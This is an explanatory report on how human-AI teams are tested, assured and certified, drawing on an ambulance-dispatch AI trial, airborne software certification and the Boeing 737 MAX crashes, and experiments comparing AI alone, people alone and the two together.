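# Testing, assuring and certifying human-AI teams

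## What it means to certify people and AI together

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system that carry out a task together, such as a doctor who reads scans with a program's help or a driver whose car steers itself on the motorway. Certifying such a team means that an authority formally decides that the people and the system together are fit for a stated use. Authorities know how to approve machines and license people, but a good machine and a competent person can still make a poor team. Ambulance dispatch is a well-measured example.

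### An alert on a dispatcher's screen

When a caller in Copenhagen reports that someone has collapsed, the dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic, has to work out over the phone whether the person's heart has stopped. If it has, the dispatcher sends an ambulance and talks the caller through chest compressions. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a machine-learning model that analyses each call second by second and displays an alert on the dispatcher's screen once the estimated probability of cardiac arrest passes a threshold.

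Over 16 months the model processed 169,049 calls, 1,110 of them about confirmed cardiac arrests. It flagged 85.0% of the arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But the model also raised false alarms much more often. Only 17.8% of its alerts concerned a real arrest, compared with 55.8% of the cases that dispatchers identified. Scores like these come from *component tests*, which test the AI alone or the person alone.

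In a *team test*, representative people use the AI on the real task or a realistic simulation, and the testers score the joint result. Blomberg and colleagues ran one with emergency dispatchers, showing them the AI's alert in only a random half of the calls it flagged as cardiac arrests. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. They took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups, although the model had flagged the arrest after about 1.4. In 22 calls, the alert was correct but the dispatcher never recognised the arrest.

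More than four in five alerts were false, so a dispatcher who hesitates over one is not obviously making a mistake. *Reliance* is how far a person acts on what the AI says or does. It is well calibrated when it matches the AI's actual reliability, and that is hard to achieve when alerts are usually wrong but occasionally save a life. The investigators concluded that they should have given the dispatchers more training.

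The trial does not rule out a small benefit. The investigators chose a sample size to detect a ten-point difference, but the control group's recognition rate was already 90.5%, which left less than ten points to gain. The two recognition rates also cover only arrests that the model correctly flagged, not those it missed. A dispatcher who had come to take the absence of an alert to mean there was no arrest would do worst on the missed ones. That would be *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking.

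Calculating the team's score from the two component scores, instead of testing the team, would probably give a misleading result, because the same calls seem to be hard for both the model and the dispatchers. If they missed arrests independently of each other, at least one of them would catch 1 − (0.15 × 0.225), or about 96.6%, of arrests. But dispatchers working without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the model had flagged and only 77.5% of arrests overall, so they probably did badly on the ones that the model missed. This comparison is rough, because the trial left out some kinds of call, such as those where someone had already started resuscitation.

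A more recent trial had somewhat better results. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, gave dispatch nurses at two Swedish sites AI risk scores to help them decide which low-priority patient should get the first free ambulance. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) report in their review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, that the nurses chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the scores and 62.5% without, but they rate the trial's risk of bias as high. Of the 18 studies in the review, only this trial and the earlier one were randomised. Eleven others developed a model on past records without checking it on independent data, so for most dispatch AI the only available evidence is a score for the AI component alone.

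### Six words that people mix up

This field's vocabulary is unsettled. In August 2026 the US standards institute NIST was still asking the public, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation. The definitions below follow the most common usage.

*Testing* means collecting data on what a system does, and *evaluation* means comparing that data with what the system ought to do. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, make this distinction in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). In Copenhagen, counting the model's hits and false alarms was testing, and deciding whether they were good enough was evaluation. That decision depended on facts outside the model, because obeying every alert would have sent out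 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, a 2.7% increase that one city might be able to handle and another might not.

A system can pass *verification* and still fail *validation*. Boban (2025), in *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for the British public sector, defines verification as confirming that the system matches its specified requirements, and validation as confirming that it is fit for its intended use in real conditions. If the Copenhagen specification had required the model to process every call, the system would have failed verification, because undersized servers let it process only about three quarters of them. Fixing the servers would not have validated the system, because its intended use was to help dispatchers recognise more cardiac arrests, and the trial found no clear sign that they did so even on the calls it did process.

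*Assurance* means giving justified confidence, through evidence and argument, that a system meets stated claims. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2021) ties assurance to a definition of trustworthiness with three conditions. The system must dependably do its job well when used correctly, dependably avoid doing undesirable things when used correctly, and dependably be used correctly "when paired with the humans it is intended to work with". Most component testing doesn't cover the third condition, which is where the Copenhagen alert had problems.

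*Certification* is a formal decision by an authority that a system meets set requirements for a stated use. A certificate applies only within its *operating limits*, which are the tasks, conditions, users and staffing it names. A certificate for the dispatch alert might cover nurses and paramedics with specified training who take calls in Danish under the current protocol. It would not cover volunteers on a night shift in another country, even with identical software.

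### Claim, evidence, argument

Engineers in safety and cybersecurity routinely set out their assurance in an *assurance case*, a structured document that links claims about a system to evidence by explicit argument. For the Copenhagen alert, the top claim might be that dispatchers with the alert recognise more cardiac arrests than dispatchers without it, at an acceptable cost to other patients. That claim is too big to test in one go, so the writer breaks it down:

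1. The model flags most arrests, and early. (Evidence: 85.0% flagged, and in the trial calls about 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest.)
2. Dispatchers act on correct alerts. (Evidence: the randomised trial.)
3. The service can absorb the false alarms. (Evidence: the estimate of 2.7% more urgent ambulance trips.)
4. The software runs whenever calls come in. (Evidence: server logs.)

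The argument is the reasoning that connects these to the top claim: if the model flags arrests that dispatchers would miss, and dispatchers act on the flags, then more patients get help in time. Writing it out this way makes the weak points easy to find. The evidence on server uptime contradicts its claim, though better hardware would fix that. The evidence on dispatchers' behaviour does not support its claim, and improving the model's hit rate cannot change that. A developer who reported only the 85.0% would have offered evidence without an argument.

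Tate describes testing as producing the evidence for such arguments. One therefore starts with the argument, deciding what has to be true and then which tests would show it. How much evidence is enough depends on who must decide and what is at stake, so a regulator protecting the public may want more than a manufacturer or an insurer.

### What the person is there to do

Which claims belong in the case depends heavily on the person's role. There are five common ones, and they fail in different ways.

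A person who *takes advice* makes the decision and may ignore the AI, as the dispatchers did. The evidence has to cover both correct and incorrect advice, because rejecting correct advice or accepting incorrect advice can hurt the team's performance.

Where a person *must approve*, the AI proposes an action and nothing happens until someone agrees. The danger is that the person approves proposals without checking them. Boban suggests recording the override rate, the percentage of AI decisions that human operators overrule, and notes that a high rate may point to distrust or to a poor model. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because the AI may be excellent or the approver may have stopped reading the proposals. To tell which, testers can plant proposals they know are wrong and count how many are approved.

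When a person *can veto*, the default is reversed, and the AI acts unless someone objects. The test therefore has to show that people notice bad actions and object in time. Another of Boban's measures, the rate at which staff later reverse the AI's decisions, helps somewhat, but it only captures errors that someone eventually noticed and only when the action is reversible.

Someone who *supervises* watches a process that mostly runs by itself and steps in when it goes wrong. For this role, Boban's framework includes the mean time to shutdown, measured from when an operator starts the shutdown to when the AI is fully off. This measure is useful, but it omits the time the operator took to notice the problem, which in many accidents will be longer. Testing how quickly operators notice problems takes long, dull sessions with rare faults.

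Finally, a person may have to *take over* when the AI reaches its limits. Tate argues that a self-driving car cannot be trustworthy if it sometimes needs its driver to act decisively after hours of boredom. The National Academies' *HSI Processes and Measures of Human-AI Team Collaboration and Performance* (2022) names the relevant measure, out-of-the-loop recovery time, which is how long a person who has not been controlling the process needs to regain control of it. (HSI is human-systems integration, the practice of designing systems around the people who run them.) A test will understate the recovery time if it uses a fresh volunteer who knows that a handover is coming.

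### Three sources of uncertainty

The same National Academies chapter identifies three sources of uncertainty in any human-AI team. One is the behaviour of people in and around the team. Dispatchers differ in how they treat an alert, and callers in how they describe a collapse. Another is the environment. The committee's example is an AI for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that developers discovered only in the field.

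AI adds blind spots, which are conditions where the system fails in ways its designers did not foresee. For example, a Tesla once mistook the moon for a traffic light. Lee and colleagues report that missed cardiac arrests were often associated with misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers saying the patient was breathing normally, and language barriers.

The committee observes that earlier aids such as radar were meant to reduce the operator's uncertainty, while AI adds some of its own. An AI's blind spot and a person's inattention each do little harm alone, but together they can let a harmful error through. Testing the AI only with alert people, and people only with an AI that is right, will miss that combination.

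### Why one test is not enough

Even a sound team test only shows how a team performed on a particular date. *Drift* is change over time in the AI, its users or its surroundings that makes earlier test results less valid. Lee and colleagues expect dispatch models to deteriorate as terminology, protocols and the mix of cases change, which can happen even if the software stays the same. A software update can also change how people act, even if it only slightly alters what the screen shows. The National Academies therefore want user testing before each software update, especially when the update changes how people interact with the system.

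*Lifetime testing* starts with the requirements and continues through development, use and every update until the system is retired. It needs *re-certification triggers*, which are events or measured changes, chosen in advance, that require the authority to review the certificate. A trigger could be a new dispatch protocol or a fall in the share of correct alerts that dispatchers act on.

That last trigger concerns the people, who also drift. Tate points out that operators' trust shifts with experience. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), another chapter of the Air Force study, describes how the division of labour keeps changing as the user grows more confident and the machine may take on more of the work. A person listed on a certificate as approving each action may in practice have become a supervisor who glances at a few. Boban adds that staff who serve as the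 backstop for an AI can lose the skills that role requires. People can also improve. Blomberg and colleagues list as a possible weakness of their trial that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and done better on the calls without them.

### No general certificate exists

No authority issues a general certificate for human-AI teams, and conventional software certification, which checks a program against fixed requirements, is no substitute. In 2022 the National Academies listed how to certify machine-learning systems in real-world use as a research question. Their 2023 study found "no clear standards" for testing systems in which a person and a machine pass work back and forth. NIST has since begun work on a general standard for AI testing but has published only an outline of it. The *Proposed Zero Draft* is meant to contribute to voluntary standards, which would not require anyone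 to seek a certificate.

Several industries have built parts of a system for certifying people and AI together. Nuclear regulators look at how whole control-room crews perform, vehicle authorities approve driver assistance that depends on an attentive driver, and medical regulators have begun to plan for AI that changes after approval. Aviation and air defence have developed relevant methods and have also had disasters, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and incidents in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

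## Airborne software certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Software that helps fly an airliner goes through one of the most demanding approval processes in engineering. The process relies on assumptions that suit conventional programs but not learned models or people. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, involved no AI, but they exposed a wrong assumption about how pilots would respond when an automatic function went wrong.

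### From hazard to tested code

The work starts with a *functional hazard assessment* of the airplane, in which the manufacturer works out what would happen if each thing a system does stopped or went wrong. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out the scale in its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A "major" failure, which significantly cuts safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the airplane, may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may be able to cause it.

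The limit of one in a billion flight hours goes back to Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of the airplane's systems. They therefore wanted accidents caused by the systems to happen less than once per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner's systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways, so they divided that rate by 100 to get the limit for each type of failure.

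Testing alone cannot show that a system fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out that if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. Supporting that rate would take about a billion hours of testing, or roughly 115,000 years. Regulators therefore also look at how the developers built the software.

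The standard for certifying airborne software is DO-178C. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces the series back to 1982. A joint US and European committee finished the current version in 2011, updating a 1992 text rather than rewriting it, so its main ideas are much older than today's machine learning. Each program is assigned a level from A to E based on the worst effect its failure could have, and the level determines how many objectives the developers have to meet. Level A has 71 objectives, according to Rapita Systems, a company that sells tools for testing such software.

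| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How often the failure may happen, roughly | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Once in a billion flight hours | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | Once in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | Once in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | Once in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 |

Suppose developers are building a stall warning at level A. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, the *angle of attack*, is too steep. The developers first write a high-level requirement that the warning sound when the angle of attack exceeds 14 degrees and the airplane is in the air. They break this down into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then write the code. Throughout, they keep records that link each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement, which is called *traceability*. Code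 that can't be traced to a requirement may do something nobody asked for.

The tests also come from the requirements. One test might set the angle to 15 degrees in flight and check that the warning sounds. The developers then measure *structural coverage*, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. At level C the tests have to run every statement, and at level B they also have to take every decision in the code both ways. At level A they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the stall warning that takes three tests: steep and airborne (warning), steep but on the ground (silence), and airborne but not steep (silence). In an example from LDRA, another toolmaker, a decision with six conditions has 64 possible combinations but needs only seven tests.

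Finally, the developers freeze the configuration. They identify and store the exact version of every requirement, file and test result, so the authority knows which program the evidence applies to.

Holloway and Graydon rewrote the reasoning behind DO-178C as an assurance case. They found that this reasoning depends on a separate safety process and on the system requirements given to the software team. Developers can therefore meet all 71 DO-178C objectives and still deliver a dangerous program if whoever wrote the requirements was wrong about the airplane or its pilots.

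### Five premises

One sentence was enough to specify the stall warning's behaviour in advance. Developers of a neural network that reads runway signs from a camera can specify the result they want but not the steps from pixels to answer, because training sets those steps as numbers called weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) compares such networks with DO-178C's objectives and concludes that developers cannot trace weights to requirements. Developers can reach full structural coverage, but it means little, because the code that runs a network is simple arithmetic and a single random input may execute all of it.

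Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless found that a network could meet every objective at level D. In their scheme, the trained network replaces the low-level requirements, for which level D has no objectives. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) argues for going one level higher, to C, where failures can be major. But it excludes structural coverage as unrepresentative and relies on testing to show that the network matches the high-level requirements. Conventional certification can thus accommodate some learned components where the stakes are low. Regulators need another approach for higher stakes, and European regulators are writing separate guidance for machine learning.

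The closest thing to a specification for people is a checklist, which lists the steps a pilot should take but is poor evidence of how the pilot will act.

One premise of testing is that a test gives the same result each time. A neural network whose weights are fixed mostly meets this premise, since the same picture normally produces the same answer. But a repeatable answer to one picture is little evidence of how the network will handle the next. If the stall warning works at 13 and 15 degrees, an engineer can read the code and see why it will work at 20. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, with a network one can only hope that what works on the training examples will work on similar ones.

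People do not meet the premise that a test can be repeated. A pilot who has handled a surprise failure in the simulator will not be surprised by it the next day, so testers cannot run the same test on the same person twice. They can test many crews instead, but this produces a spread of responses, and DO-178C has no provision for that kind of result.

One premise of certification is that the version in service is the one that was tested. Dmitriev and colleagues meet this premise by considering only neural networks that stop learning before they fly. A system that kept learning in service would violate it, and people also violate it because their behavior changes over time.

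Conventional software changes too, and aviation has a procedure for that. The FAA expects any modification to an approved airplane to come with at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety assessment. The result may be one sentence confirming that nothing else is affected, or a whole new plan. But the procedure works only because somebody decides to make the change and can describe it. A developer who retrains a network knows that it has changed but may not be able to say how its behaviour differs. When a crew gradually comes to trust its autopilot more, there may be no record of any change.

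Aviation engineers don't assume that evidence about the parts carries over to the whole. They separate programs so that one cannot corrupt another, and they treat failures as independent only if they can show that they are. The FAA warns that failures which are minor or major individually can be catastrophic in combination. Separating a person from a machine is much harder, because the person's job is to react to what the machine does. In a cockpit, one broken sensor can mislead the automation and distract the pilots at the same time. Even a model that catches most cases may not clearly improve the team's results, as with the Copenhagen dispatch alert.

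*A safety analysis can assume that the operator responds correctly.* Manufacturers use measured failure rates for pumps and sensors, but they have no such figures for pilots. According to the FAA, calculating the probability of crew errors is "not currently considered feasible". If the signs of a failure are recognisable and the response is not too much work, manufacturers may treat the response as certain to succeed, in effect giving it a probability of one. This is defensible for a familiar failure with a clear warning, but much less so for an AI system that can be wrong in unfamiliar ways and give no sign of it.

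Aviation's rules about human factors go well beyond those of most industries using AI. In 2013 the FAA adopted a rule to address how flight deck design contributes to crew error, based on recommendations a working group made in 2004. Such rules can make mistakes less likely, but safety analysts also need to know how often crews will still make them, and the rules don't provide that number.

### Guards, and people as guards

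Bloomfield and Rushby would still use classical assurance for systems that contain AI. Its central principle is that engineers must understand the critical parts of a system almost completely. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, so they change the design by adding a *guard*, a simpler component that checks what the AI does and keeps it within safe bounds. For example, a learned autopilot might propose commands while a short conventional program blocks any that would stall the airplane. The guard then needs the strict assurance, and the AI needs much less.

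The approach also makes testing practical. If the way engineers built a system makes them 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults, then a failure-free test justifies confidence in about ten times as many hours of operation. They would need 10,000 hours of testing to cover 100,000 hours in the first year of service, and the experience of that year could then support confidence in the next. Bloomfield and Rushby caution that this tenfold gain may not apply to systems containing AI.

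They acknowledge a limit to their approach. The guard on a self-driving car needs the positions of the other cars, and finding them requires machine learning. They therefore propose layers, in which simpler systems guard the guards that use AI.

This argument is convincing for machines, and it means that the failed premises are not a reason to abandon the classical method. But in a human-AI team the guard is often a person, as on the 737 MAX, where Boeing's safety assessment relied on the crew. A guard is supposed to be the simplest and best understood part of the system, and nobody has a near-complete understanding of a busy pilot. Applying the classical principle consistently therefore requires either much better evidence about the person or a guard that isn't a person.

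### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, in redesigned housings that tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which operated only when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. A high reading from one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate MCAS.

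In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation as a "major" hazard in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with ordinary movements of the controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls and would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The NTSB does not define "immediate" in seconds. The FAA's flight-test guide used the same wording, and Boeing applied these assumptions to flight controls on all its models.

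Boeing tested the assumptions with pilots in a simulator. The testers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it, so the trim wheel turned, the control column became heavy and the nose went down. But they did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this, so the pilots did not face the other alarms that such a sensor sets off. The test covered pilots and automation together, but on an easier task than real crews would face. When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator, and its classification did not change.

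### What the crews faced

On three flights, a sensor on the captain's side gave a false high reading. Each time, the captain's control column began to shake around takeoff, as it does to warn of a stall, and the displays on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down.

The first crew, on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, landed safely. They countered several of the movements before they noticed that the airplane was trimming itself. The captain then used a pair of cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and disconnected it again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

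The same airplane's next flight was Lion Air flight 610, with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots used the switches on the control wheel to counter each movement, but they only partly countered the last few. All 189 people on board died.

In November 2018 the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the symptoms of a false reading and tell pilots to leave the cutout switches in the cutout position. Four months later the same kind of fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. After the second automatic movement, the crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the nose was already trimmed too far down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS then activated again, and the crash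 killed 157 people.

The NTSB found that in all three cases the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely worked out what was happening only after several MCAS activations. The fault that triggered MCAS also triggered alarms that made the problem hard to recognise. An FAA rule already required that pilots be able to detect and understand alerts easily even when several appear at once, but Boeing had not examined the alerts' combined effect in its simulator tests or its safety assessment.

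The assumption about pilots also influenced the design. A hazard's class depends partly on what the crew can do about the failure, and it determines how reliable the equipment has to be. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not recover, the natural class would have been "catastrophic", and the fail-safe principle would have required a design in which one faulty sensor could not cause the hazard.

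### One percent or thirty

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on such an assumption. Suppose that a fault occurs once in 1,000 flight hours and leads to an accident unless the crew responds correctly. The manufacturer assumes that crews miss the response 1% of the time. The expected accident rate is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000 per flight hour.

If crews really miss it 30% of the time, the rate is

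1/1,000 × 30/100 = 3/10,000, or about one accident in 3,300 flight hours.

That is 30 times higher, with the same software and hardware. To restore the original figure through engineering alone, the manufacturer would have to make the fault 30 times rarer.

A small simulator study can find an error this large. If the true miss rate were 30% and testers put 20 crews in a simulator without telling them what was coming, about six crews would miss the response, and the chance that all 20 would get it right is less than one in a thousand. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is 1% or lower would take about 300 crews in a row without a miss. If a fault occurs every 1,000 hours, crews could miss only one response in a million to meet the one-in-a-billion limit, and no simulator study could show a rate that low. For the worst hazards, the machine therefore has to be safe enough that little depends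 on the crew.

The miss rate also has to come from a test in which crews face this fault together with everything else it sets off. Boeing's simulator sessions could at best have given the rate for a stabiliser that moves by itself in an otherwise quiet cockpit.

### What has changed since

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted Boeing to reassess the MAX, and other manufacturers to reassess their US-certified airliners, taking all the possible alarms into account. It also wanted foreign regulators to be told about the problem. It asked the FAA to develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots and then write them into its rules. It also asked for standards for systems that show pilots which of several alarms matters most, and a requirement to install those systems. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, stressed that the recommendations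 dealt with the assumptions and did not analyse the pilots' actions.

The need for better methods was already known. According to the NTSB, a joint study by the FAA and industry found in 2002 that nobody had a way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design.

Congress passed a certification reform act in 2020, and in August 2024 the FAA replaced its 1988 guidance on safety assessment. The new guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how long pilots take to respond to failures. Manufacturers that rely on the crew to handle a failure should now verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. In complex situations, they may need to confirm these points in a simulator or in flight. The FAA also says that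 crew action should not be a substitute for good system design.

The guidance improves on assuming "immediate action", but it still relies on an assumption about how the operator will respond. It is voluntary, still treats the probability of crew error as impossible to calculate, and may allow the response to be counted as done based only on a review by specialists.

The binding rule that came with it, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect on September 26, 2024, and mainly tightens the treatment of hidden faults that become dangerous when something else fails. It lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, from 1999, 2002 and 2014, but none of the seven from 2019. The 2014 recommendation, that manufacturers justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology, does overlap with the 2019 ones.

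Congress also reacted to how systems can grow during development, as MCAS had. The FAA now has to check at several milestones whether changes have made a system "novel or unusual", according to a summary of its notices by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA). GAMA's review of the recommendations that followed the crashes (GAMA, 2023) covers assumptions about crews, pilots' response times and the choice of representative pilots for tests. In December 2024, GAMA sent regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil a report on how to predict crew errors, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024). The NTSB had asked for this kind of method, but this one comes from industry and is not required.

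In June 2026 the FAA proposed a broad revision of its standards for airliners and described the revision as deregulatory. A summary by the aviation trade group NATA, *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026), highlights changes for cabin interiors, evacuation, placards and security. In August the FAA released a draft update of its human-factors guidance on cockpit controls. *FAA Invites Comments on Flightdeck Controls AC Draft* (Wilder, 2026) reports that the draft covers touchscreens, cursor devices and speech recognition, and that emergency controls would have to be red, or light up red when pilots need them.

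## Experiments that compare AI alone, people alone and the two together

Boeing's safety assessment relied on an assumption about pilots that nobody had tested under realistic conditions. Experiments can replace such assumptions with measurements. The most useful ones score the AI alone, people alone and the two together on the same tasks. This shows whether testing the AI and people separately predicts how the team will do, and it usually doesn't.

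### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, help people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

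The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which mostly meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

Working alone from the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

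The transcripts show why the models' knowledge often didn't reach users' final answers. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms that mattered. Of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Users were also bad at choosing among the models' suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of those users finally listed, so users did hardly better than if they had picked at random.

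The models could also be inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

Two tests without human participants would not have revealed most of this. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model got more than 80% of the questions right while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with an LLM that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

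The participants acted out scenarios and were not ill or frightened, and the models date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the tested models already had enough. A newer model would help if it were better at getting users to mention missing symptoms and at making its main suggestion clear. Only a test with real users can show whether it does these things better.

### A hundred earlier experiments

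The chatbot result fits an older pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

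On average, human-AI combinations did better on the measured outcomes than people working alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

Results varied widely around the average. In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations performed worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, combinations performed better (g = 0.19), though there were few such experiments and the gain could be due to chance. Results differed even more depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

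In two tasks run by the same experimenters, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people and AI together outperformed both alone in only one. The AI scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, and together they scored 69%. At classifying birds, the AI scored 73%, people scored 81%, and together they scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They did not test that explanation, but if it is right, it would be a problem for any plan to have people supervise an AI that is better at the task than they are.

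Giving people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this is partly because participants had no chance to learn. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only ten papers included such feedback. Among experiments that provided explanations, those with feedback tended to show a gain over the better partner working alone (g = 0.30, though this could be chance), while those without it showed a clear loss (g = −0.31).

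No experimenter deliberately varied the feedback, so the difference may have another cause. It is still relevant to the design of team tests. Staff who find out within minutes whether the AI was right may learn when to trust it, so a test without feedback could underrate them. A dispatcher who seldom hears what happened to the patient should not get feedback in a test either.

### Newer models

Results with chatbots have been mixed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians using GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning. Physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

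*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of teams. It analyses answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, given first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, which put the team ahead of both. Even Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got 39% alone, raised it by 16 points. Participants also improved on questions that the AI could not solve, so they can't simply have been copying its answers.

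This study and Bean's both used GPT-4o but got opposite results. A likely reason is that the tasks differed. A multiple-choice question contains all the information the model needs, while Bean's participants had to work out which symptoms to mention and had no list of answers to choose from.

Riedl and Weidmann also looked at an older dataset in which 1,621 people received the AI's advice and explanations but could not talk to it. These people did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong. Conversation may therefore protect against errors in a way that displayed advice does not, although the two datasets also differed in tasks and models.

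In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5-mini, on questions that included detecting deception and checking facts. The model alone got 68.9% right, and a majority vote of people got 49.9%. When the researchers sent each question to whichever of the two seemed more confident, the score was 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between them would have reached just under 78%. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception tasks it was no guide at all.

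*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar result with versions of Gemini and Sonnet. On one set of 717 items, Sonnet alone scored 53.4%, and so did the best method tested for combining it with people. Always choosing correctly between Sonnet's answer and the people's answer would have scored 70.4%.

A human-AI team sometimes does better than either the person or the AI alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a conventional algorithm proposed how much stock to order, an LLM adjusted the proposal and a person made the decision. The team earned about 10% more than the better of the person or the LLM working with the algorithm alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with an LLM found the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for students without one. The LLM helped the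 students a lot, but comparing them with unaided students cannot show whether they did better than the LLM would have alone.

| Task and AI | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |
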